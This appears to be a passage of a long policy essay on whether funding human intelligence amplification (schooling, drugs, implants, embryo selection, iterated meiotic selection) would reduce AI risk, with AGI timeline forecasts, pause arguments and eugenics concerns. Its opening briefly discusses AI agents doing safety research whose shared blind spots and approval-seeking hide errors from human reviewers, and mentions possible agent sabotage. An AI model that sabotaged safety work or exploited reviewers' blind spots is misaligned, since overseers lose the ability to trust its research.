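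The study's main limit is that it covered only "well-characterized" failures, as its title says. Each one had good tests before the agents began, so nobody had to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that harder faults may appear only during work that lasts for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. AI capabilities research gets feedback more easily, so it might advance faster than safety research even if agents do both.

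In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why that limit is serious. They are concerned with the decision to release a new system, when somebody has to judge from all the research whether it is safe. They think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Researchers can't put a dangerous system in charge of a power grid to see what it does, so they rely on indirect tests and have to guess what the results mean.

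They also have to combine the tests. If three independent tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system, the chance that it passes all three is 0.1%. If the tests share a blind spot and always fail together, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to share more blind spots than human research does, because copies of one model have the same training. Agents also learn from human approval, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety research the first sign of an error could be the release of a misaligned system, even if no agent attempted sabotage.

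If human judgement is the weak point, people with better judgement would help. This is a better argument for amplification than the shortage of researchers, and *If Anyone Builds It* expresses hope for researchers who can recognise their own blind spots. But most people couldn't check an enhanced researcher's theory of alignment any more easily than an AI system's. They would have to trust the theory because they trusted the researcher, as patients do with surgeons. Unlike a surgeon with a record of past operations, the researcher would have no record of aligning superintelligence, because nobody has one.

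The August study counts against the idea that another dollar for alignment achieves nothing. At $960 a search, the $2 million at the low end of the enhancement round's range would pay for about 2,000 attempts to fix a known fault, excluding the cost of graphics processors. But nobody has 2,000 important faults with reliable tests. The next alignment grant may therefore do more good by paying people to find new faults and design tests for them, which researchers of ordinary ability can do, than by paying for more attempts to fix the old ones.

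## How far can human ability be raised?

The people who decide whether an AI system is safe need good judgement, but most research on raising mental ability measures IQ instead. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 205. Nothing a doctor or teacher can offer today comes close, and the methods that might reach it in theory depend on biology that nobody has yet worked out.

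### Schools, exercises and drugs

Schooling has the best evidence of any method. Cleverer children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate its effect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies that avoided this problem. Some compared pupils who had to stay longer because a government had raised the school-leaving age with the pupils before them, who did not. Others compared children born just before and after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of teaching. Across more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the type of study.

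That is a large effect for something governments already know how to provide. But multiplying it by ten would be rash, because the gains may not keep adding up, and some may be particular skills that the tests happen to reward. Rich countries already send nearly all children to school for a decade or more, so countries where many children leave early have more to gain.

Brain-training companies hope that practising small tasks will improve people's general thinking. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, a review by Daniel Simons and colleagues (2016), found extensive evidence that people get better at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they get better at similar tasks, and little evidence that training helps with everyday thinking. Someone who practises recalling strings of digits gets better at that, but probably not at noticing a gap in a company's safety argument.

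Stimulants can make people try harder without making them think better. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers spent longer and tried more combinations but chose slightly less valuable sets. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

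The evidence on electrical stimulation of the brain through the scalp is mixed. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking from single sessions of direct current, but a 2023 review by Shrey Grover and colleagues found modest improvements from alternating current.

Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason to doubt easy gains, which he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawbacks, it would probably have spread through the population long ago. Some of the drawbacks no longer matter, such as needing more food, but the argument is still a reason to doubt that a simple pill could make people geniuses. He is also open to funding smaller gains, as long as they improve people's ability to solve hard problems. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, he excludes treatments that only keep people awake, lift their mood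 or clear brain fog, which rules out most of what stimulants do.

### Implants and edited brain cells

A brain–computer interface records electrical signals from neurons, and a computer turns them into commands. These devices have let people with paralysis move a cursor or produce speech, but that restores a lost ability rather than raising a normal one. To make a healthy person cleverer, the computer would have to send useful information back to the brain. Benson-Tilsen points out that programmers don't know how to write code that would do this for someone working on a difficult philosophical problem.

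He is more interested in connecting parts of the brain to one another. Long nerve fibres make up about half of the human brain by volume but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that fast communication between distant areas is worth the large amount of energy it uses. Electrodes and wires might add more of this communication. He guesses that a major effect would need more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so adding a million would damage the brain.

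Geneticists have found many variants that are slightly more common in people with higher IQs, and gene editing would write these variants into an adult's brain cells. Delivering the editing molecules to enough cells is hard, and the editors damage DNA. Some of the relevant genes act in childhood, so editing them in an adult would be too late. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be a very large gain, but he isn't a trained biologist and has no trial to support the figure. In his 2026 list of projects, he is himself sceptical that editing adults could have large effects.

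### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple implants the one with the highest predicted IQ. The prediction is a polygenic score, which counts the relevant variants in an embryo's genome and gives more weight to those with a stronger link to IQ. The expected advantage over a randomly chosen embryo is:

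gain = *i* × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

Here *i* is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal curve. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between siblings, measured in IQ points. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and those genetic differences, where 1 is perfect.

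Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the genetic differences between embryos from the same parents. That figure follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation occurs within families, since √(0.5 × 0.5) × 15 = 7.5. With perfect prediction, selecting the best of ten embryos would produce an average gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

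Real scores are far from perfect. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Their score captured 4.3% of the variation in IQ, while a perfect score would capture 50% under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption. The accuracy is the square root of 4.3/50, or 0.29, so the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points, compared with about 3 in the simulations.

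Larger genetic studies will improve the scores, but only up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, calculates that limit for scores based on common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* makes its own, lower estimate of the limit.

| What the score captures | Expected gain from ten embryos | Source |
|---|---|---|
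| All genetic differences, if these account for half of the variation in IQ | 11.5 points | Shulman and Bostrom |
| All common variants, if these account for a third of the variation | about 9 points | *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* |
| The best score that larger studies could produce | about 6 points | *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* |
| 4.3% of the variation, as in a real 2019 score | about 3 points | Karavani and colleagues |

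One reason to prefer the lower estimates is that polygenic scores predict less accurately within families than between them, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains. Suppose educated parents carry certain genetic variants and also fill the house with books. The variants will then predict their children's test results partly because of the books. Siblings grow up with the same books, so the score loses that part of its accuracy when it ranks siblings, which is what embryo selection requires.

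Benson-Tilsen cites a newer polygenic score that captures more than 12% of the variation in IQ. If it predicted IQ equally well within families, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would yield a gain of 5.7 IQ points. *Science fictions* puts the share captured by existing scores at only 4.9%, which would reduce the gain to 3.6 points.

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%. A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos that a clinic can test, and the number falls as women get older. With five embryos, the 2019 score yields a gain of about 2.5 points.

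These are averages, and individual children vary widely. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, the score captures 15% of the variation in IQ, and the score and the parents' own IQs together account for the entire genetic contribution. Average parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the population average. The researchers also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

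An IVF cycle in the United States usually costs more than $10,000, or $4,000 per IQ point at a gain of 2.5 points. For a health ministry, that is a poor return. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise people's IQ for less than a dollar per point. Even if that figure were a hundred times too low, removing lead would cost less per point than IVF. Benson-Tilsen replies that the gain from removing lead is available only once.

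### Seven standard deviations

One round of embryo selection couldn't produce an IQ of 205 even with perfect prediction. The chosen embryo would have to be 14 standard deviations above the average for its siblings, and an average couple would need about 10<sup>44</sup> embryos to expect one like that. Very clever parents would need fewer, but still an impossible number.

Repeated selection could raise ability much further. If scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could combine them into new embryos, choose the best and repeat the process without waiting for a child to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

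Benson-Tilsen favours a related method, iterated meiotic selection, in which scientists would repeatedly trigger the cell division that makes eggs and sperm and keep the best cells each time. If someone can make this work in cells that keep growing in a dish, he thinks it could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. IQ would rise by less. A score that captures 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, which he rounds down to a third, so ten standard deviations of selection would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

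By his own calculation, the average child would get less than halfway to the goal he set. But if these children's IQs varied around their new average as much as other people's do around 100, roughly one in 10,000 would be seven standard deviations above today's mean, compared with one in a trillion now. For the average child to reach that level with the same amount of selection, the score would have to account for 49% of the variation in IQ, which is nearly all the variation that Shulman and Bostrom assume is genetic.

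The calculation also depends on the assumption that thousands of small effects, measured in ordinary people, keep adding up in a genome unlike anyone's. This is not absurd, since breeders have changed chickens and maize enormously by selecting over many generations. But chickens bred to grow fast often have bad legs and weak hearts.

Scientists could also edit the variants directly into an embryo, or into a cell that later becomes one. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, in which he had tried to alter a single gene. Because each variant has a tiny effect on IQ, strong amplification would take a great many edits, and each edit would risk damaging the DNA.

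Methods that start from laboratory-grown cells must also reproduce the chemical marks that eggs and sperm carry. These marks affect which genes an embryo switches on, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen calls getting them right the main bottleneck, and researchers haven't solved it. Repeated selection and large-scale editing are the only methods for which anyone can sketch a calculation that approaches seven standard deviations, and neither is ready to use. Adult gene editing falls well short even on optimistic estimates, and too little is known about brain interfaces to estimate their upper limit.

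### What IQ leaves out

Benson-Tilsen concentrates on IQ because it is much easier to measure than wisdom, strategic ability, empathy or sanity, which he also wants to increase. Geneticists need measurements from very large samples. Karavani and colleagues used an IQ score based on cognitive tests of more than 230,000 people, and no existing test of wisdom is good enough to be worth giving to that many. If Harari is right that wisdom means knowing which goals are worth pursuing, selecting for IQ could give people more power to pursue foolish goals.

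Some kinds of good judgement seem to have little to do with IQ. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a research review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, found that people's tendency to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe has very little relation to intelligence. A clever executive who wants to release a new AI system may therefore be no better than a less clever one at judging the evidence for its safety. This counts against the hope, expressed on the If Anyone Builds It website, that modestly enhanced researchers might recognise their own blind spots. But the research covered people of ordinary ability, and someone far beyond that range might be different.

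Selecting for IQ may also bring unwanted traits. Carmi Lab notes that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ overlap with risks of autism and anorexia. A commenter on *New cause area* worried that selection could produce less happy and less cooperative people. Benson-Tilsen replied that the correlation with autism is slight, that most other mental disorders are linked to lower IQ, and that parents could select against these risks at the same time. Selecting for more traits is possible but reduces the gain in each, because the embryo with the best score for IQ will often not have the best scores for the others.

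### Children, parents and access

An adult who takes a stimulant accepts the risk herself, but a child can't consent to her parents' choice of genes. Benson-Tilsen admits this and replies that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health. Children don't consent to the genes they get by chance either, but a clinic that alters a genome is responsible for any mistakes, which may take decades to show. McMahan and Savulescu (2023) note in *Reasons and Reproduction* that many bioethicists prefer selecting embryos to editing them for this reason.

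Nobody has established the long-term effects of polygenic embryo screening on children's health. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which examined scores for breast cancer risk, does not recommend polygenic screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos. Clinics in some countries sell the screening anyway, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*.

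In *Human Enhancement for Whom*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that parents, the child and the wider world all have legitimate interests in reproductive decisions, and that these interests may conflict. The objection is particularly strong when the purpose of enhancement is to reduce the risk from AI. A girl whose parents or government wanted an alignment researcher might prefer to play the cello. Benson-Tilsen wants a "motivational firewall" between his hopes for humanity and parents' choices, so that nobody can use those hopes to justify pressuring them. If the firewall works, parents may choose health, height or no enhancement, and society will get fewer of the geniuses he hopes for.

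Rich families would probably get embryo selection first. Human Progress' *The Potential of Embryonic Screening* quotes the reply that computers also began as a privilege of the rich, and that a laptop now costs $65. But a child born before embryo selection became cheap couldn't get it later, the way someone who couldn't afford a computer in 1985 could later buy one. Even free treatment would give some families much less than others, because existing polygenic scores work considerably worse in people without European ancestry.

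### Eugenics

In the twentieth century, governments sterilised people against their will in the name of better heredity, and the Nazis murdered people for the same reason. Defenders of genetic choice distinguish those programmes from "liberal eugenics", in which parents decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the older programmes as coercive, state-run and based on bad assumptions about heredity. Benson-Tilsen rejects the word "eugenics" even for the liberal version. He wrote a long essay on the history, *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, to work out how society could avoid repeating the abuses.

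The distinction depends partly on keeping the state out, so it is harder to defend when the state pays. A government that funds reprogenetics to cure diseases can leave the choice to parents, but one that funds it because the country needs cleverer people to handle AI has a goal for its citizens' genes, even if it never forces anyone. Later governments could also use the technology for other ends. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* mentions scores for criminality and same-sex behaviour alongside those for intelligence, and a dictator might use such scores even if they predict very little.

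Voters also seem to care what reprogenetics is used for. In a US survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, about 81% of respondents approved of screening embryos for cancer risk and 77% for schizophrenia. Approval was lower for traits that aren't diseases. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that only 30% of the public supports using reprogenetics to raise intelligence.

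The subject has also caused bitter arguments within effective altruism. One of the movement's main critics is the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes the blog Reflective Altruism. In *Blog update* he says that he likes many things about the movement and wants to change others. He has written a series on "human biodiversity", a label for claims about genetic differences between races. In comments on the EA Forum, which serves the movement, he lists the speakers he objects to at Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, for every year from 2023 to 2026. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, by an attendee, describes a crowd interested in eugenics and what it calls "scientific racism", but adds that fairly few of the people there were effective altruists. Another forum post, *An instance of white supremacist and Nazi ideology* (2024), found that a pseudonymous advocate of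 genetic enhancement had also written for a magazine that appeared to have many white nationalist connections.

This history affects whether the public can trust the people who would decide how to use a polygenic score, though not whether the score can rank embryos. It also does harm even if nothing comes of the technology. A commenter on *New cause area* said that reopening the subject drives people away from the movement and damages its work in poor countries. The commenter also reported being tired of writing the same comment every six months. Benson-Tilsen asked readers to judge him separately from that history, saying that he was interested only in differences between individuals. That is a fair answer for himself, but a public programme would need rules that bind people with other motives.

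### What the law allows

Embryo selection for intelligence is legal in the United States, but starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in much of the world. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. The US Congress has blocked it since 2015 by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

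The bans reflect both fears about safety and objections to designing children. Better methods could reduce only the fears about safety, so a country might one day allow editing for a fatal disease and still forbid it for intelligence.

Since 1996, Congress has used its spending bills to bar NIH from funding research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. The US government could fund the genetic statistics and much of the stem cell work needed for strong amplification, but it would have to change the law before funding experiments that turn stem cells into embryos. For now, the most controversial part of the work is left to private donors and other countries.

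## Would the results come before advanced AI does?

A couple who chose an embryo today could have a child in 2027. If that child became a scientist, she would probably begin her own research around 2050, later than most forecasts for AGI. Basic neuroscience is slow too. Nearly everything that could help people handle AI within a year or so is some kind of training.

### How long the research takes

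A hospital can run a reliance drill this month and learn the same day which of its doctors accept an AI system's mistakes. It would have to keep repeating the drill, because people's skills can decline within months of starting to rely on AI. Other ways of protecting mental ability take far longer to affect decisions about AI. For example, a baby who avoids lead poisoning in 2027 is unlikely to run a government ministry before the 2060s.

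Basic neuroscience takes decades, and large budgets have not changed that. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an Oxford audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human brain* (2019). The European Commission backed his plan, which became the Human Brain Project and ended without the simulation. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part, called the project's output "fragmented and mosaic-like" in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project did produce EBRAINS, a set of tools and imaging data that scientists anywhere can use to run simulations.

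The American BRAIN Initiative concentrated on tools from the start. It has put roughly $4 billion into more than 1,500 projects, according to *The BRAIN Initiative*, an episode of the Stanford podcast *From Our Neurons to Yours*. *BRAIN @ 10* (2024), published in *Neuron*, describes the results as a remarkable success. But reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the evidence of impact in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* incomplete, because the study had no comparison group of other grants. Ordinary grants might have produced much of the same progress. The initiative's own staff wrote in *Reflecting on a decade of BRAIN* that they were "still just at the beginning".

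Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports some progress on addiction, neurodegenerative disease and implants that restore vision. This progress is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but it doesn't make a healthy official better at judging whether an AI system is safe.

AI may speed up the work. Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect it to drive much of the next stage of brain mapping. An essay in The Transmitter is more cautious, noting that the first large AI models of the brain have only just appeared, after researchers spent three decades making their data compatible. But if neuroscience speeds up only because AI has become much more capable, the arrival of advanced AI will be closer too.

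Amplifying adults' intelligence would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In *FAQ*, his reply to people who think AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics, Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult methods if he thought they could succeed within a couple of decades, but he doubts they can. Researchers have to develop each new implant or drug, then wait months or years while a volunteer learns to think with it, and they may end up with only one data point. They can't test on animals because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to people. Geneticists, by contrast, can learn which variants matter from the billions of people already alive.

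That saves time only if regulators accept today's population as a sufficient test. A reader of *FAQ* objected that any side effects of combining many small genetic changes would take decades to measure. If scientists needed ten years to develop a method and the first children were born in 2037, those children would be adults by 2057. If a cautious regulator waited until then to allow wide use, the first large group would reach adulthood around 2077.

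### When forecasters expect AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made one of the best-known forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Toby Ord, Bostrom's co-author on the reversal test, discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) and adds his own forecast. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed dates for two versions of AGI. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, as well as "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events.

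| Forecast | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes four tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
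| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the 22-year spread comes from the definitions. Ord chose his threshold because he thinks it marks the deadline for solving alignment, which makes it the most relevant one here. But it is hard to measure, and a reader of *Broad Timelines* on the EA Forum expected people to argue for years about whether AI had reached it. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so the median implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also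 said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The late end of each forecast matters more than the median for slow research. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord's 80% range is three to 100 years.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but thinks people are too confident that it will. He argues that current models got most of their skills by copying what people had written, that they need far more data than a person does to learn something, and that they are poor at producing good new concepts. Recent results count somewhat against the last point. An AI system disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of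 mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that he was impressed, but he thinks AI hasn't yet shown that it can produce the rare ideas that start a new field. It isn't clear that building AGI requires such ideas, since many small improvements may be enough.

### What finishing earlier is worth

Even someone who expects AGI by 2040 can have a reason to fund research that will finish in 2060. More money brings the finishing date forward, and this matters only if AGI arrives between the new date and the old one. If AGI comes before both dates, the results are too late either way. If it comes after both, they would have been ready without the extra money. So:

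gain = chance that AGI arrives between the two dates × cut in risk from having the results ready

Suppose a programme would take 35 years at its present budget and 25 with more money. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives between years 25 and 35, and having the results by then would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the extra money lowers the risk by one percentage point.

A pause in AI development can change the answer. If governments stopped AI progress for 25 years, starting now, and the programme continued, AGI that would have arrived within ten years would instead arrive in 25 to 35 years. The table compares three invented forecasts, with the cut in risk kept at 10 points.

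| Forecast | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years | Chance in years 25 to 35 | Gain without a pause | Gain with a 25-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 2% | 0.2 points | 6 points |
| Middle | 35% | 10% | 1 point | 3.5 points |
| Long | 15% | 20% | 2 points | 1.5 points |

Without a pause, the money does ten times as much good on the long forecast as on the short one. A pause would make the gain larger on the short forecast than on the long one. It would reduce the gain on the long forecast because it would often delay AGI until after the programme had finished anyway. Someone who holds the short forecast and sees only a 5% chance of such a pause should expect a gain of about 0.5 points, mostly from the possibility of a pause.

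Benson-Tilsen's own version, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022), is more detailed. He assumed a 5% chance of AGI each year, which makes it about as likely as not within 14 years. He also assumed that amplified people have no chance of solving alignment until 20 years after the method of amplification is invented, and that they then need to complete ten stages of research, each taking two years on average. Under these assumptions, having the method in five years rather than ten lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points.

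The plan takes 40 years on average once the method exists. On these assumptions, a method that arrives in ten years would lead to a solution in time in only about 8% of cases, compared with about 10% if it arrives in five. The calculation also assumes that AGI always causes a catastrophe unless the plan works first, and that the plan always works if it has time. Benson-Tilsen tells readers to scale the result down for both reasons. If each assumption were true half the time, and independently, the gain from having the method five years earlier would be about 0.6 percentage points.

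The result also depends heavily on the forecast chance that AGI arrives late. If AGI has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 28% chance that it is more than 25 years away, nearly three times Kokotajlo's figure. At 10% a year, the same five-year speedup is worth only about 0.4 percentage points before any scaling down. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a ten-year speedup is worth roughly one percentage point, which matches a 10% yearly chance and a programme that finishes in 40 years instead of 50.

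In the formula, the programme has no effect on when AGI arrives. If research on the mind also brings AGI closer, some of the gain disappears.

### What a pause would be for

Benson-Tilsen's first priority is a ban on AGI research, but he asks what people would do with the time it would give them. He compares a pause without progress on a lasting solution to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. He regrets not starting work on amplification a decade ago.

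He also points out that if there is only one lasting solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. A funder can therefore compare amplification with AI policy by asking which gains a year for less money. Nobody knows either price, but if they are similar, policy work seems the better choice. A longer pause would help every slow project, including alignment research and brain mapping, while a faster reprogenetics laboratory would mainly help reprogenetics.

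According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. But during a long pause, people remain exposed to war and engineered diseases, and they may build up computing power that makes AI advance suddenly when the pause ends.

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. He told Wiblin that a pause implies development will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would first have to find a compelling case for lifting it. That would suit amplification, since nobody would have to guess in advance how long the research would take or how long the children would take to grow up.

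Ord thinks people could keep to such a ban because they have shown similar restraint about genetics. Many intellectuals around 1900 expected everyone to change the genetic makeup of future generations once it became possible. Scientists have since gained some of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it, which Ord attributes to a change in what people think is right. He hopes for a similar change about AI. But a society with strong enough moral norms to refuse superintelligence might also go on refusing to edit embryos for intelligence, in which case the pause would produce no geniuses.

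### Could the promise of amplification slow AI down?

Work on amplification might affect AI before any enhanced child grows up. Benson-Tilsen suggests that visible progress on a credible plan would weaken the motive for building AGI. If so, the plan could delay AGI and so gain some of the time it needs. He presumes the effect is not very large, since many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification.

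Even a small effect seems doubtful. Readers of *New cause area* objected that a shortage of clever people is not what drives developers, and the long wait strengthens that objection. An investor who expects a data centre to pay for itself by 2032 has no reason to cancel it because a laboratory may produce brilliant adults in 2057. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that AGI companies exist to build AGI and will do so whether or not they have a good justification. That is too strong, because the companies depend on investors, staff and governments, some of whom care about the justification. But those people could respond just as well to a plain warning about AI, without waiting for progress in genetics.

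### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

Ord thinks that because experts disagree, everyone should have a broad forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and that society should spread its work across early and late dates. He would have people specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), similarly asked in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* for work that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as work for the next ten.

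He argues that slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book, for example, takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His other examples are founding a research field, completing a PhD and training students. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

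Amplification takes much longer than anything on that list. On Ord's forecast, a project that pays off in 2038 keeps half its value, and one that pays off in 2057 keeps less. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the gain from strong amplification would make up for this, and in principle it could. But Ord also expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected over time, which makes direct work on them especially valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

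Ord's argument has different implications for philanthropists and governments. He suspects that AI risk specialists may be doing too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving late, which gives a donor like Tallinn a reason to put some money into amplification. He thinks governments and the rest of the world are doing too little to prepare for it arriving early. Governments already fund a great deal of neuroscience that will take decades to produce results, so a minister who followed Ord's advice would probably start with measures that could help before 2030, such as AI safety research and training for the officials who oversee AI.

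## Would research on the mind also speed up AI?

An AI developer can use a finding about the brain as soon as a journal publishes it. If amplification works, some of the people it makes smarter may later work for AI companies. Either effect would lower *c*, the amount by which a million dollars of human cognition research reduces the risk from AI, and could make it negative. Moving the million from AI capabilities would still reduce the risk, as long as brain research speeds up AI less per dollar than AI research does. If *c* were negative, moving it from AI safety would both reduce safety work and speed up AI.

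### What brain science gave to AI

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs do, and showed that networks of such cells could carry out logic. Their paper was the only one John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections, much as brains do. This idea was central to the development of modern neural networks, according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*.

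Research on cats helped computers recognise images. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one exact place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program in 1980, and Yann LeCun later combined it with a better training method. In 2012 a network of this type won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field switched to neural networks.

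Reinforcement learning owes a lot to experiments on how animals learn. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. For a single signal, such as a bell before food, their rule amounts to:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and food worth 1, a rat that expects nothing at first will expect 0.1 after one trial and 0.19 after two. It stops learning once the food is no longer a surprise. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton extended the idea so that a change in what the learner expects next also counts as a surprise. A backgammon program can then learn that a move was bad without waiting until it has lost the game.

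These discoveries took decades to matter much to AI. Hubel and Wiesel published their first results on cats in 1959, 53 years before the image contest, and no funder could have predicted where they would lead. If the delay were still that long, most basic brain research started today would come too late either to bring AGI closer or to help people handle it. But the delay has probably shrunk, since an AI company can now test a promising idea within weeks.

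### What it gives now

Modern chatbots run on transformers, a type of network that barely resembles the brain. Transformers have no internal dynamics and no sense of time, according to The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wants neuroscience and AI to work together, admitted in a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) that transformers are almost a counterexample to his case. The historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), says nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks.

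Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations to see how much neuroscience and AI still borrow from each other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and growing but narrow, and that recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how it works. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page suggest more influence. One argues that citations can miss ideas that people carried from one field to the other, and the other argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence.

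David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist with a post at Stanford, has worked in both neuroscience and AI, including almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In an interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he discusses how the two fields have diverged and where they might still meet. Presenting the interview, the magazine forecasts that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI developers in the long term.

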